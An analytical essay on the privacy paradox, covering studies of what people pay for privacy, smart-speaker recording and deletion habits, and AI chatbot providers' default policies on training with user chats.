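Solove gives the example of a customer who tells an online bookstore the name of her favourite book for a $1 discount. We can conclude only that she thought the risk of telling that store, on that occasion, was low enough to take for $1. She hasn't put a price on privacy in general, her own privacy, her personal data, or even the title of the book. If the book were highly critical of her employer and the store were going to tell her boss, she would probably want a lot more.

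A customer who shares data for a discount does not give up all privacy in it, because she may still have a legal right to see the data, to have the company delete it or to expect the company to keep it secure. The discount compensates her for some extra risk. Strong privacy laws might therefore make people willing to sell their data for less, in which case a low price would be a poor argument for weakening those laws. People can also value privacy for the sake of others, much as someone who never votes may still value the right to vote.

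Some behaviour follows specific risks, as Solove suggests. He cites a study by Zeynep Tufekci in which many people listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation on social media profiles. Phone numbers are less sensitive by most standards, but the odds of a man listing his were three times those of a woman. Solove infers that women were avoiding unwanted attention. A general question about online privacy would not detect this caution.

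Solove's argument can easily explain the pizza result. Giving a friend's email address to a project at one's own university carries little obvious risk, and a student who does it for a slice of pizza may still protect her medical records. The wallet result is harder for him to explain, because moving a wallet up the list doesn't change its risks, so the students it swayed can't have been responding to risk alone. Solove accepts that people make snap judgements based on whatever is on their minds, but the more a choice depends on incidental factors such as list order, the less sense it makes to call it an assessment of risk.

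The gift card results are even harder to reconcile with Solove's argument, because the data, the recipient and the $2 were the same for everyone. By his reasoning, we could conclude that a woman who kept the $12 card judged the risk worth taking for $2. But the gap between the two groups of card holders implies that roughly four in ten shoppers would have chosen differently had they started with the other card, so even that narrow conclusion reads too much into a single choice. The women also said little about risk. Those who took the anonymous card gave reasons such as not wanting anyone to link purchases to them, and only one said that her card seemed safer.

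Both experiments therefore support Solove's warning against inferring how much people value privacy in general from a small transaction, and they support it more strongly than his own account of risk requires. They give less support to his claim that attitudes and behaviour are in line. When a student says she wants to avoid government surveillance and then takes a wallet that exposes her to it because it came first, her statement and her choice concern the same risk, so the difference between general attitudes and specific choices does not fully explain the mismatch.

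### What choices reveal when the stakes are plain

If context can excuse every disclosure, no behaviour could count as evidence that people care little about privacy. The law professor James Cooper had made the opposing case in 2017, before Solove's article. He argued that surveys "tell us only that privacy, like most other things, has value", and that policymakers need to know what people will give up for it. He also said that people accept small sums for their data even when they are fully aware of the trade. Disclosing one favourite book is almost no evidence of how little someone values privacy, but turning down every chance to protect herself, knowing what was at stake each time, would be some evidence.

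Solove himself reports a case that fits this reply. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people about Gmail, which at the time automatically scanned the content of users' emails. On average, people rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% said they would pay for a version without it, and the median amount among those people was $15 a year. Both questions were about the same practice, so a mismatch between general and specific questions can't explain why people found the scanning intrusive but would pay little or nothing to avoid it.

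People may refuse to pay for privacy even if they value it, because they think a company should not charge them for leaving their letters alone. They were also asked to buy privacy they did not have, which is the same framing that made the women with the $12 card look indifferent. In a survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein that Solove cites, people would pay $5 a month for data privacy but demanded $80 a month to give it up.

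Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made the stakes much plainer in an experiment with 610 people recruited online, reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. Everyone supplied some personal data, then chose between a standard basket of products and one personalised by an AI system. The personalised basket was worth more immediately but could cost money later. For some participants, the cost came from a data leak that let a pricing algorithm offer them a worse deal. For others, a lottery imposed the same cost without a leak. Any difference between the two groups would therefore reflect a dislike of the leak itself, beyond the money it could cost.

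When participants knew that the chance of the cost was 30%, about half chose the AI, whether the cause was a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, fewer chose the AI if the threat was a leak. This partly supports Cooper's side, since people who knew the odds treated a leak like any other financial risk. But users of real assistants, like the woman who pastes her hospital letter into ChatGPT, don't know how likely a leak is.

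Vague odds may have affected choices by changing what people expected. A participant might assume that a lottery's odds are near the middle of the range and that a company's data security is near the worst end. Cofone also attributes seemingly paradoxical choices to uncertainty. But in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, uncertainty made people more cautious.

The participants then bid real money for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. A random draw set the price, and participants bought the label only if their bid was at least that high, so they did best by bidding exactly what it was worth to them. On average, they bid slightly more than the label would save them. That is far from the indifference to privacy that commentators have inferred from people giving up data for small discounts and free pizza. However, the sums were small, with 50 of the experiment's coins worth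 $1, and the label was perfectly reliable, unlike any real privacy badge.

### What users would pay for a more private assistant

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user saw six pairs of imaginary assistant subscription plans and picked one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the provider trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

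Zou used a standard model of choice in which each plan has a score:

V = a × human review + b × training + c × sponsored answers + d × price

The model predicts that someone choosing between plans 1 and 2 will pick plan 1 with probability e^V₁ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂). A computer finds the values of a, b, c and d that best fit people's choices. Dividing a by d gives the monthly price difference that would offset human review.

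| Plan feature | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | roughly the same | roughly the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Users valued preventing human review of a conversation nearly four times as much as keeping it out of training. The UK users surveyed by Malki and colleagues had the same priorities. The figures rise with the sensitivity of the task and with the user's own concern. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at over $15 a month and avoiding training at almost $7. In this setting, people who said they were more concerned also made choices that placed a higher value on privacy, as we would expect if they were weighing a specific risk.

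The dollar amounts are less reliable than their order, because nobody had to pay. An extra $1 a month made people only about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. If people reacted twice as strongly to a real bill, every value in the table would halve, but human review would still come first. Zou also left out cases where people rejected both plans, so the figures describe people willing to take one of them.

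Participants owned neither plan, so they were in the same position as the mall shoppers with an open choice. A user who already had a guarantee against human review might demand more than $11.20 to give it up. The survey by Tran and colleagues offers a hint of this reluctance. Most ChatGPT users said they would not give chatbots access to personal data in exchange for more personalised answers, though that too was only a stated intention.

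More than 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Some of the others may have found free protection, such as an opt-out from training, or found no plan that offered what they wanted. Roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, which makes it hard to judge whether they needed a plan with more protection.

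Concern about privacy matters more in this study than Zou suggests in concluding that knowledge, not concern, determines whether people protect themselves. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting history, than otherwise similar users who did not. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more tools. The most concerned users, four points above the least concerned, would therefore have used about 0.67 more tools, twice the difference associated with knowing the policy.

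The link with knowledge may also arise because people discover the training policy when they open the settings for another reason, such as deleting their history. In the MIT experiment, giving students more information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices into line with their preferences. To find out whether chatbot users are different, a researcher would have to tell a random half of them about the policy and compare how many in each half then change their settings.

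## Alexa: worry about listening devices and a privacy setting few people used

Amazon released the Echo, a smart speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, in November 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Owners of smart speakers have had more than a decade to decide what to do about an always-on microphone at home. The speakers also come with specific privacy controls, such as a mute button and a page for deleting old recordings, so researchers can compare owners' worries about a device with what they do about it.

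### How a speaker listens

An Echo's microphones pick up everything said near them, but the device is designed to send sound to Amazon only after a small program on the speaker detects a wake word, usually "Alexa". Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Echo to see how this detection worked. The program gave each possible wake word a confidence score from 0 to 1. Above 0.57, the speaker's light came on and it began streaming sound to Amazon. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it registered a near miss and sent nothing. The threshold for streaming dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music.

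The audio stream to Amazon begins about half a second before the wake word. A more powerful program on Amazon's servers checks the word again. If it finds no wake word, Amazon ends the stream, but the device has already sent a second or two of sound. If both programs mistake another sound for the wake word, the device can send 10 seconds or more. Schönherr and colleagues also found that the Echo sent sound from its microphones only while its light was on, so this model, at least, was not secretly transmitting every conversation in the house.

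Smart speakers wake by mistake fairly often. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to a set of smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. The speakers woke by mistake up to 0.95 times an hour. Most of these activations were short, but for some devices one in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to catch part of a private conversation. The same clip often failed to wake the same speaker again, so an owner can't simply learn which words to avoid.

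In 2025, Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of Alexa based on generative AI. Signing up turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word, "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the assistant may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request.

### Seventeen owners and seventeen people who decided against it

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) studied 17 people who used a smart speaker and 17 who had considered getting one and decided not to. In July 2017, the users kept a diary for a week, noting when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but didn't, and when it activated by mistake. The researchers then interviewed them at home. They did not mention privacy in the recruitment material, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it.

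None of the diaries recorded any attempt to protect privacy. Most users had put the speaker in the busiest part of the home so it would hear them, and nobody mentioned privacy as a reason for where they put it. Eleven knew what the mute button was for, but only two used it, and the one who used it most wanted to stop a child from playing with the speaker. All but two users knew they could look up their old recordings, but only one had deleted any.

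Four users said that having to press a button would defeat the purpose of a hands-free device. Others doubted that the button worked. Nine said their first thought would be to unplug the speaker if they wanted it to stop listening, and one said she understood electricity but not what the button did "behind the scenes". Amazon says in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that the button disconnects power to the microphones, but an ordinary owner has no easy way to check.

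Many users were also unconcerned because they thought that nobody would want to hear them, or that recording everything would take too much storage. Lau and colleagues point out that even if recording every home were impractical, a company could record everything in a few particular homes if someone compelled it to.

Eleven of the 17 users accepted that they were giving up some privacy for convenience, including two who had once been very careful with their data but had stopped trying. The other six had not thought about the trade-off or preferred not to. One user had not connected smart speakers with privacy until the interview.

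Of the 17 people without a speaker, eight had decided against one because of privacy and nine because they saw too little use for one. A study of only speaker owners or only chatbot users therefore misses people who stayed away because they were worried about privacy. These counts don't show how common each reason is, because the researchers excluded people who had never considered a speaker or whose main objection was the price.

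Oxford Sparks' *How consumers are navigating the Amazon/Alexa data dilemma* describes interviews in which most participants had received their Alexa device as a gift or for free, so owning one doesn't prove they chose it. They distrusted Amazon, and a minority unplugged or deactivated the device when they weren't using it.

### What owners did when they heard their own recordings

In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) asked people about recordings of their own homes, because general questions about privacy tend to get vague answers. In February 2019, 116 American owners of Amazon or Google speakers installed a browser extension that retrieved their stored recordings and selected up to five at random. The owners listened to each recording and answered questions about it. The researchers never had access to the recordings.

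Amazon and Google both kept recordings indefinitely at the time, and 48% of owners knew this. Another 41% believed the companies stored recordings only temporarily, and 4% believed they did not store them at all. Owners also had incomplete knowledge of the controls.

| What owners knew or had done | Number of the 116 owners |
|---|---|
| Knew they could review old recordings | 51 (44%) |
| Also knew they could delete them | 28 (24%) |
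| Had deleted any | 9 (8%) |

The figure in the last row is low partly because many owners did not know how to delete recordings. About a third of those who knew how had done so. If everyone had known and had behaved the same way, about 37 owners would have deleted something instead of nine. That estimate is probably too high, because people who want to delete a recording are more likely to find out how. But when the researchers asked owners whether they would delete the recordings they had just heard, 45% said they would delete at least one.

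The other 55% would have kept every recording they were shown, even though they didn't have to search through menus to delete one. Owners who knew about deletion but had never used it said they had nothing they needed to delete because their requests were so mundane. People do mostly ask for mundane things. In a 2025 YouGov survey reported by Gizmodo, 59% used their voice assistant to check the weather.

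People may judge their recordings harmless because they misunderstand what the recordings reveal, so low use of the privacy setting doesn't necessarily show indifference. In 2019, YouGov found that 57% of smart speaker users thought nobody could identify them from their recordings. But a request for the local forecast gives a clue to where someone lives, and a request to call a friend includes the friend's name.

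Owners classed more than 10% of the recordings they heard as noise, television or music, or speech that nobody had addressed to the device. The true share of accidental recordings was probably higher, because the extension had already removed those that the assistant had detected as mistakes. Users in the diary study had found such recordings funny, but in this study they were a frequent worry among the 28% of owners who had ever had privacy concerns about their speaker.

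Only 19% had taken any step to protect their privacy from Alexa, most often by turning off the microphone or unplugging the device. The gap between 28% and 19% is modest, and far smaller than any gap between general worry about data and the use of one particular control. The 19% were not necessarily among the 28%, and the study probably missed the most wary owners, who would be unlikely to install a stranger's extension that retrieves recordings of their homes.

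The same owners were much less relaxed about other people's voices. Of those who would delete a recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason and about 8% mentioned a guest. One parent felt "differently about this one because it's a recording of my child's voice". This is some evidence for Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which it matters whose information is being shared. A child's request for a song reveals no more than an adult's, so a simple count of likely harms would not distinguish the two. But a parent might reply that a child has more years ahead in which the recording could cause trouble.

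Owners' views also depended on how the recordings would be used. They accepted the use of 74% of recordings to improve the assistant, but objected to the company using 49% of recordings for its own promotional offers and 65% for offers from other companies. Umar Iqbal, a researcher featured in WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, has studied how Amazon infers people's interests from what they say to its speakers and uses those interests to target advertising.

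Owners' preferences differed most clearly from the companies' practice on storage time. The companies were keeping recordings forever. Owners found that unacceptable for 47% of the recordings, but accepted keeping 91% for a week. Some 78% said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if they had the option. After the study, Google let users opt in to automatic deletion after three or 18 months. Malkin and colleagues doubted that this would have much effect unless it was on by default.

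### The people who listened

The owners in that survey also said that letting employees listen was unacceptable for 31% of their recordings, twice the share for computer analysis. At the time, the public did not know that employees were listening. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed people to transcribe and annotate what customers said to Alexa. That July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported that Google's contractors listened to recordings, and the Guardian reported the same of Apple's. Some of the recordings contractors heard were intimate.

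American searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked that April, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*. The companies paused much of the work. Apple and Google then moved to an opt-in, so that people would review recordings only from users who agreed. Amazon considered removing everyone from human review automatically, but instead kept it on by default and let customers opt out. The company considered human review "critically important to making Alexa better", according to the privacy association IAPP's summary of a GeekWire report. Cluley, in *Amazon now lets you opt-out of having humans review your Alexa conversations*, warned that opting out did not stop the speaker from uploading recordings.

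Speaker owners still worried about people listening to their recordings, as chatbot users later worried about people reading their chats. For *Privacy and Smart Speakers* (2021), Lutz and Newlands surveyed British owners of Amazon and Google speakers about seven types of privacy concern. Owners worried most about third parties, such as contractors who listen to recordings. They rarely took steps to protect their privacy, though whether they did depended partly on their concerns.

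There is little sign that the reports hurt sales. Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa, and it now says over 600 million exist. The first 100 million took a little over four years to sell. If the next 500 million took about six, average sales rose from roughly 25 million a year to more than 80 million.

Those totals include televisions, headphones and other products that people may buy without wanting Alexa, and one household can own several. Sales might also have grown faster without the reports, and existing owners might have kept their speakers but said less to them. Still, if customers had rejected Alexa in large numbers, these totals should show some sign of it. When Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in June 2019, two months after the first report, many people who still owned a smart speaker were concerned about data collection.

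### A setting that fewer than 0.03% of customers used

For a few years, some Echo owners could use a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process speech on the device instead of sending recordings to Amazon's servers. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025 as it prepared to release Alexa+. In an email to customers who had been using it, the company said its new generative AI features needed the processing power of the cloud. Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used the setting, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

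A month earlier, the day before the Alexa+ launch, CNET's *Amazon Teases Big Alexa AI Upgrade Tomorrow* (2025) reported a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which 73% of voice assistant users had privacy concerns about the addition of AI. The gap between that 73% and the 0.03% who used the privacy setting looks like an extreme case of the privacy paradox, with more than 2,000 worried people for each one who acted.

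The two figures describe different people and different worries. CNET's 73% is a share of people who use any voice assistant, including those who talk only to an iPhone, and they were reacting to new AI features. Amazon's 0.03% is a share of its customers, most of whom could not have used the setting. It was available only to customers in the United States who had their device set to English and owned an Echo Show 10, an Echo Show 15 or a fourth-generation Echo Dot.

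The share of eligible owners who used the setting is the share of all customers who used it divided by the share who were eligible. Amazon did not say how many were eligible, so the table uses made-up values to illustrate the calculation.

| Customers who owned an eligible device (illustrative) | Eligible owners who used the setting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% at most |
| 5% | 0.6% at most |
| 20% | 0.15% at most |

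If 5% of customers were eligible, the rate of use among them was up to 20 times the headline figure, but still under 1%. For that rate to reach 10%, fewer than 0.3% of customers would have to be eligible. That seems unlikely, because the three eligible models were sold in Amazon's home market and one was a small, cheap speaker.

The inputs are less certain than they appear. When the option launched, PhoneArena's *Amazon finally makes your talks with Alexa completely private* named the fourth-generation Echo, not the cheaper Dot, as an eligible device. KIRO 7's *Amazon drops 'Do Not Send Voice Recordings' setting with AI upgrade* gives the 0.03% as a share of Echo users, while the Associated Press gives it as a share of "customers". If the base includes people who use Alexa only on a phone or television, a smaller part of it was eligible. These uncertainties could change the answer several-fold,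 but the setting would still be unpopular.

Low use of the setting does not necessarily mean low demand. The Independent notes that Alexa devices sent recordings to the cloud by default, so owners had to learn about the setting, find it and turn it on. One person with a supported device, quoted in the blog post *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, had never heard of it. In the 2019 survey, 24% of owners knew that deletion was possible. If the same share of eligible owners knew about this setting, the illustrative 0.6% becomes 2.5% of those who knew. That is still small, which suggests that ignorance was not the only obstacle, though the setting may well have been more obscure than deletion.

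Even an informed and worried owner could have had reasons to leave the setting off. According to Amazon's help text, quoted in the same post, some audio could reach the company even with the setting on. The setting also didn't help owners who worried mainly about advertising based on their purchases, or who didn't believe what Amazon said about its software. They might have unplugged the device instead. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes, is named after protective habits like this, which Amazon's count would not include.

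The figure is good evidence that few customers lost a setting they were using, but weak evidence of what eligible owners would have chosen if Amazon had asked each of them during setup whether to send recordings to the cloud. Their choices might also have been different if the protection had been on by default, since shoppers in the gift card experiment were much more likely to keep anonymity they already had than to pay for it.

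Amazon chose a relatively protective default for the few people it was moving. According to the email quoted by Gizmodo, anyone who took no action would switch to "Don't save recordings", under which the company deletes the audio after processing a request. But one user quoted by KIRO 7 had no interest in the new Alexa and complained that the old one's privacy had been "somewhat of an illusion all along".

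### What Alexa+ owners can still refuse

Alexa+ sends Amazon a recording of every spoken request. Owners can limit what happens to the recording afterward, but some of the limits disable a function. The table is based on Amazon's descriptions as of October 2026.

| What the owner refuses | What she loses | What Amazon still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of voice recordings | Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking | The audio during processing, and a transcript that it keeps for 30 days |
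| Storage beyond 3 or 18 months | Possibly voice ID | Recordings and transcripts until then |
| Use of her recordings to improve Amazon's services | No function that Amazon names | The recordings it needs to answer her |
| Amazon's interest-based advertising on Alexa | Advertisements matched to her interests | Her requests, which it can still use for recommendations |
| Follow Up Mode | The ability to continue without repeating the wake word | Anything that follows the wake word |
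| Listening of any kind, by muting the microphones | Voice control | Requests she types in the app |

The loss of voice ID may matter most to parents. Children's voices were among the recordings that owners in the 2019 survey most wanted to delete, but voice ID is one way Alexa can recognise a child and switch to its children's version. A parent who refuses storage has to turn on that version for a whole device, so everyone who uses the device gets it.

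Deletion also has limits. An owner can erase transcripts before the 30 days are up, but Amazon may keep other records, such as her preferences and the products she searched for, along with any system it has already trained on her data. She must use the app or website to delete them, because Alexa+ doesn't support deletion by voice command, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*. The older Alexa accepts "delete everything I said today" once the owner has enabled voice deletion. Her trust in these controls may depend on how she views Amazon's record. In 2023, the company paid $25 million to settle allegations that it had broken a children's privacy law by keeping minors' voice recordings for years.

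Local Voice Control, which Amazon still offers, doesn't replace the setting the company withdrew. It lets some Echo devices switch lights and plugs without an internet connection, but the speaker uploads the recording once the connection returns. Going back to the older Alexa doesn't restore local processing either, and Amazon leaves Follow Up Mode on for people who quit Alexa+ until they turn it off.

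## Training on chats by default: Claude's 2025 change and who opts out

In August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to train on the chats of all users of its chatbot, Claude, who have not refused. An earlier privacy policy ruled out training on users' messages or Claude's replies unless the company had flagged the chat for a safety review, the user had reported the material, or the user had explicitly agreed. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out that brought Anthropic in line with other major AI providers.

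Claude's users had their privacy protection by default, and Anthropic asked them whether to keep it, whereas Alexa owners had to turn on the privacy setting that Amazon later withdrew.

### What Anthropic changed

According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the new default covers both Claude's free version and its paid plans for individuals. It does not cover businesses, government bodies and educational institutions with their own contracts, or developers who build Claude into other software.

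Anthropic trains only on chats that a user starts or resumes once the setting is on. When a user resumes an old chat, the company may use the entire conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). If someone returns to a chat from 2024 to ask one more question, everything they wrote in it in 2024 may become training material too.

For people who allow training, Anthropic also extended retention from 30 days to five years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a chat from its servers within 30 days of the user deleting it, so someone who refuses training but never deletes anything may still have years of chats stored there. The five years apply instead to a copy in the training system, which Anthropic says it keeps in a "de-identified" form. A program can fairly easily remove a name or an email address from a chat,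 but a rare diagnosis, a small town and a job title can together identify someone, and the chat is often about those details.

Anthropic may still train on some chats after a user turns training off. If the user clicks the thumbs-down button under a poor answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it from the user's account. It also keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules, and may use them to train its safety models.

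### The pop-up, element by element

New users choose a setting when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up, which The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025) describes in detail.

The most prominent element on the screen was a large black "Accept" button for the new terms. A small switch, already on, controlled training, so anyone who pressed the button without touching the switch also agreed to training. To refuse training, a user had to turn off the switch and then still press "Accept".

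The text beside the switch began "You can help", which presented training as a favour to others. A faint "Not now" button let people postpone the decision until a deadline. Anthropic first set the deadline for 28 September 2025 and later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

According to Anthropic's announcement, people had to make a selection after the deadline before they could continue using Claude. Ignoring the pop-up therefore didn't count as agreement, although The Decoder reported that anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing training. Anthropic had preselected the option to allow training.

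Effort is a poor explanation for why people left the switch on, because they had to deal with the screen anyway and opting out took only one extra tap. They may have wanted to help, not cared, or not noticed the switch.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic said it wanted the chats to improve future models' skills, such as coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations.

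Safety is a weaker reason for the change than it sounds, because the old policy already let Anthropic train its safety models on flagged chats, which would include harmless ones flagged by mistake. Ordinary chats could still provide a narrower benefit by helping to find abuse that the flagging system misses.

When Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, asked Anthropic what had prompted the change, the company referred her to its blog post. Competition for data is probably part of the reason. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, point out that developers have already collected as much English web text as they can, which gives them a strong incentive to collect more data from their own customers.

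The Decoder called the pop-up a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice they might not otherwise make. It also argued that the design broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, under which a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

That argument works only if Anthropic relies on consent. The GDPR also lets a company use personal data if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. According to Wheeler, the new policy cites a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". If regulators reject this, the switch looks hard to defend. If they accept it, the rule about ticked boxes doesn't settle the matter, although users would still have a right to object.

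Anthropic did at least ask its users to choose. OpenAI has had the equivalent setting on in ChatGPT from the start, as The Decoder acknowledges, and a ChatGPT user can go for years without learning that it exists. But Anthropic could just as easily have shown two equal buttons with neither selected. The obvious reason to turn the switch on in advance is that more people will then leave it on.

Anthropic has not published the share of users who opted out. Even that figure would not show how much the default itself mattered, because the company also began asking people directly and changed how long it kept their data. A better test would have randomly assigned half of the users to see the switch already on and the other half to see it off.

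Users can still change their choice in Claude's privacy settings, where the switch is now under "Help improve our AI models". According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning it off keeps new and stored chats out of future training, but doesn't remove stored chats from training that has already begun or from models already trained on them. Incognito chats aren't used for ordinary training, whatever the setting.

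### The same default at other companies

Anthropic started training on Claude users' chats by default when the practice was already common. King and colleagues at Stanford University analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The policies dated from May 2025, three months before Anthropic announced its change, so the conclusion fits Anthropic's new policy better than the one then in force.

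The six companies differ in other ways. Some keep chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to refuse training. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. Google said it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in, while Microsoft said it collected data from under-18s but did not use it to build language models, according to Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*.

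A team of researchers had to read 28 documents to find this out, and OpenAI alone relied on at least six policies. An ordinary user is unlikely to read that much to learn what happens to her chats, so it is unsurprising that roughly 60% of the American users in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

OpenAI still trains on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Users can opt out in ChatGPT's data controls or through a separate privacy portal, or use a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on. At the time of that update, a choice made in the portal also applied to Sora, OpenAI's video app, but one made in ChatGPT's settings did not.

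OpenAI uses the opposite default for business customers, training on their data only if they opt in. Companies have much more bargaining power than individual users because their lawyers read contracts and many companies would refuse to send confidential documents to a chatbot that learned from them.

Google's Gemini also trains on chats by default, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. In 2025, users who turned off Gemini's activity setting to opt out of training also stopped the app from saving their chat history. Malki and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people gave losing their chat history as one reason for not opting out.

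Opt-outs have become common enough that consumer writers now publish guides to them. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026), published in September 2026, covers six assistants, including Meta AI and Grok. *Stop ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from using your chats for AI training* (Komando, 2026) offered similar advice the same month.

### What UK users knew and did

The companies give no figures on opting out, so the best available evidence comes from surveys. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 UK chatbot users and found that 28.9% knew they could opt out of training and 7.1% (15 people) had done so. All but one had used ChatGPT, and the survey predates Anthropic's change, so these figures describe a setting that people had to find for themselves.

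About three-quarters of the participants who knew about the opt-out had not used it, so ignorance explains only part of the low rate. If everyone had known about it and behaved like the participants who knew, the opt-out rate would have been about 25% instead of 7%. That estimate is probably too high, as is the similar one for deleting speaker recordings.

That 25% is close to the 26% of participants who were at least moderately concerned about training. The other 73.9% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Malki and colleagues did not report whether the concerned people were the ones who opted out, so the match may be a coincidence.

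It is less clear whether they would still not mind if they understood training better. The survey also included questions about things that can go wrong after a company trains on chats or stores them.

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |
| The model retains information after the company deletes the original | 52% | 30% |
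| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's data | 27% | 42% |
| The company sells financial predictions to credit agencies | 20% | 59% |
| A cyberattack puts chats, names and email addresses online | 52% | 63% |

The second and third scenarios could result from the first, yet more than four times as many people worried about a chatbot revealing other users' data as about training. Malki and colleagues suspect that participants took "training" to mean improving an app in a general way, as a shop might learn from its sales figures. If so, some of the low concern comes from not understanding how models work.

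People may also reasonably care more about a harm than about something that only occasionally leads to it. Many drivers fear crashes but not driving. Similarly, a model trained on chats is unlikely to repeat any particular one. The survey did not test how well participants understood that risk, so its results can't show whether those who were unconcerned had understood it.

Opting out of training would do little to prevent the two scenarios that worried people most. A company that never trained on chats could still sell predictions based on them, and a thief could still steal whatever it stored. Claude is a partial exception because opting out also avoids the five-year retention, and data the company has deleted can no longer be stolen from it. A user who thinks the setting only affects training would miss this benefit.

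### What people think opting out does

Malki and colleagues showed participants a made-up settings page and asked what would happen if they switched off training. Just over half (54%) correctly said that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought it would have no effect.

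Opting out doesn't remove chats from a model already trained on them, and every delay gives the company more chats to train on. The 36% who think opting out does remove them have a reason to put off the decision, because they expect to lose nothing by waiting. The 10% may have resigned themselves to training because they don't believe the company will honour the setting. One participant said of the companies' lack of openness, "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

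Malki and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted opting out. People were more likely to have opted out if they had a postgraduate degree, used chatbots for work or used more than one chatbot. The estimated odds were almost 18 times as high for people who used more than one. But only 15 people had opted out and the model included more than a dozen traits, so one or two different answers could change these estimates a great deal. The general direction is plausible, since employers often warn staff about confidential data, but the sizes of the estimates aren't reliable.

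The survey relied on self-reports. Some participants may have misremembered, and others may have turned off a different setting and believed they had opted out. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and more than 70% had a degree. If education makes people more likely to opt out, the rate among all UK users would be below 7%.

### A US survey of intentions

American users appear much more active in a survey reported in *From Awareness to Practice*, which Gumusel, Yan and Otenen presented in February 2026. The researchers asked 267 users how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after talking to a chatbot. About 41% said likely or very likely, 30% were neutral and 29% said unlikely or very unlikely.

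The 41% is compatible with the 7% from Britain. Gumusel and colleagues asked people to predict their own behaviour, which Norberg and colleagues found people do poorly, while Malki and colleagues asked what people had already done. The American question also covered any privacy setting and included merely reviewing it, so someone who opened the menu and changed nothing would still count.

The participants had little confidence that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly. Their average answer was 1.98 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). They also felt poorly informed about how chatbots handle data, with an average of 2.30. This combination could lead to resignation or leave people unsure which setting to change.

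People who used chatbots at least daily rated themselves as more likely to check their settings, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Frequent users have more data at stake and more chances to come across the menu. They may also be more interested in technology, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

Gumusel and colleagues recruited participants through social media and their own contacts, and about 61% were under 35. They did not mention privacy when recruiting, which should have reduced the number of people who took part because they already cared about it. But the sample is not representative of American users, so the 41% is best treated as a rough measure of what people intend to do.

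### An experiment that changed only the default

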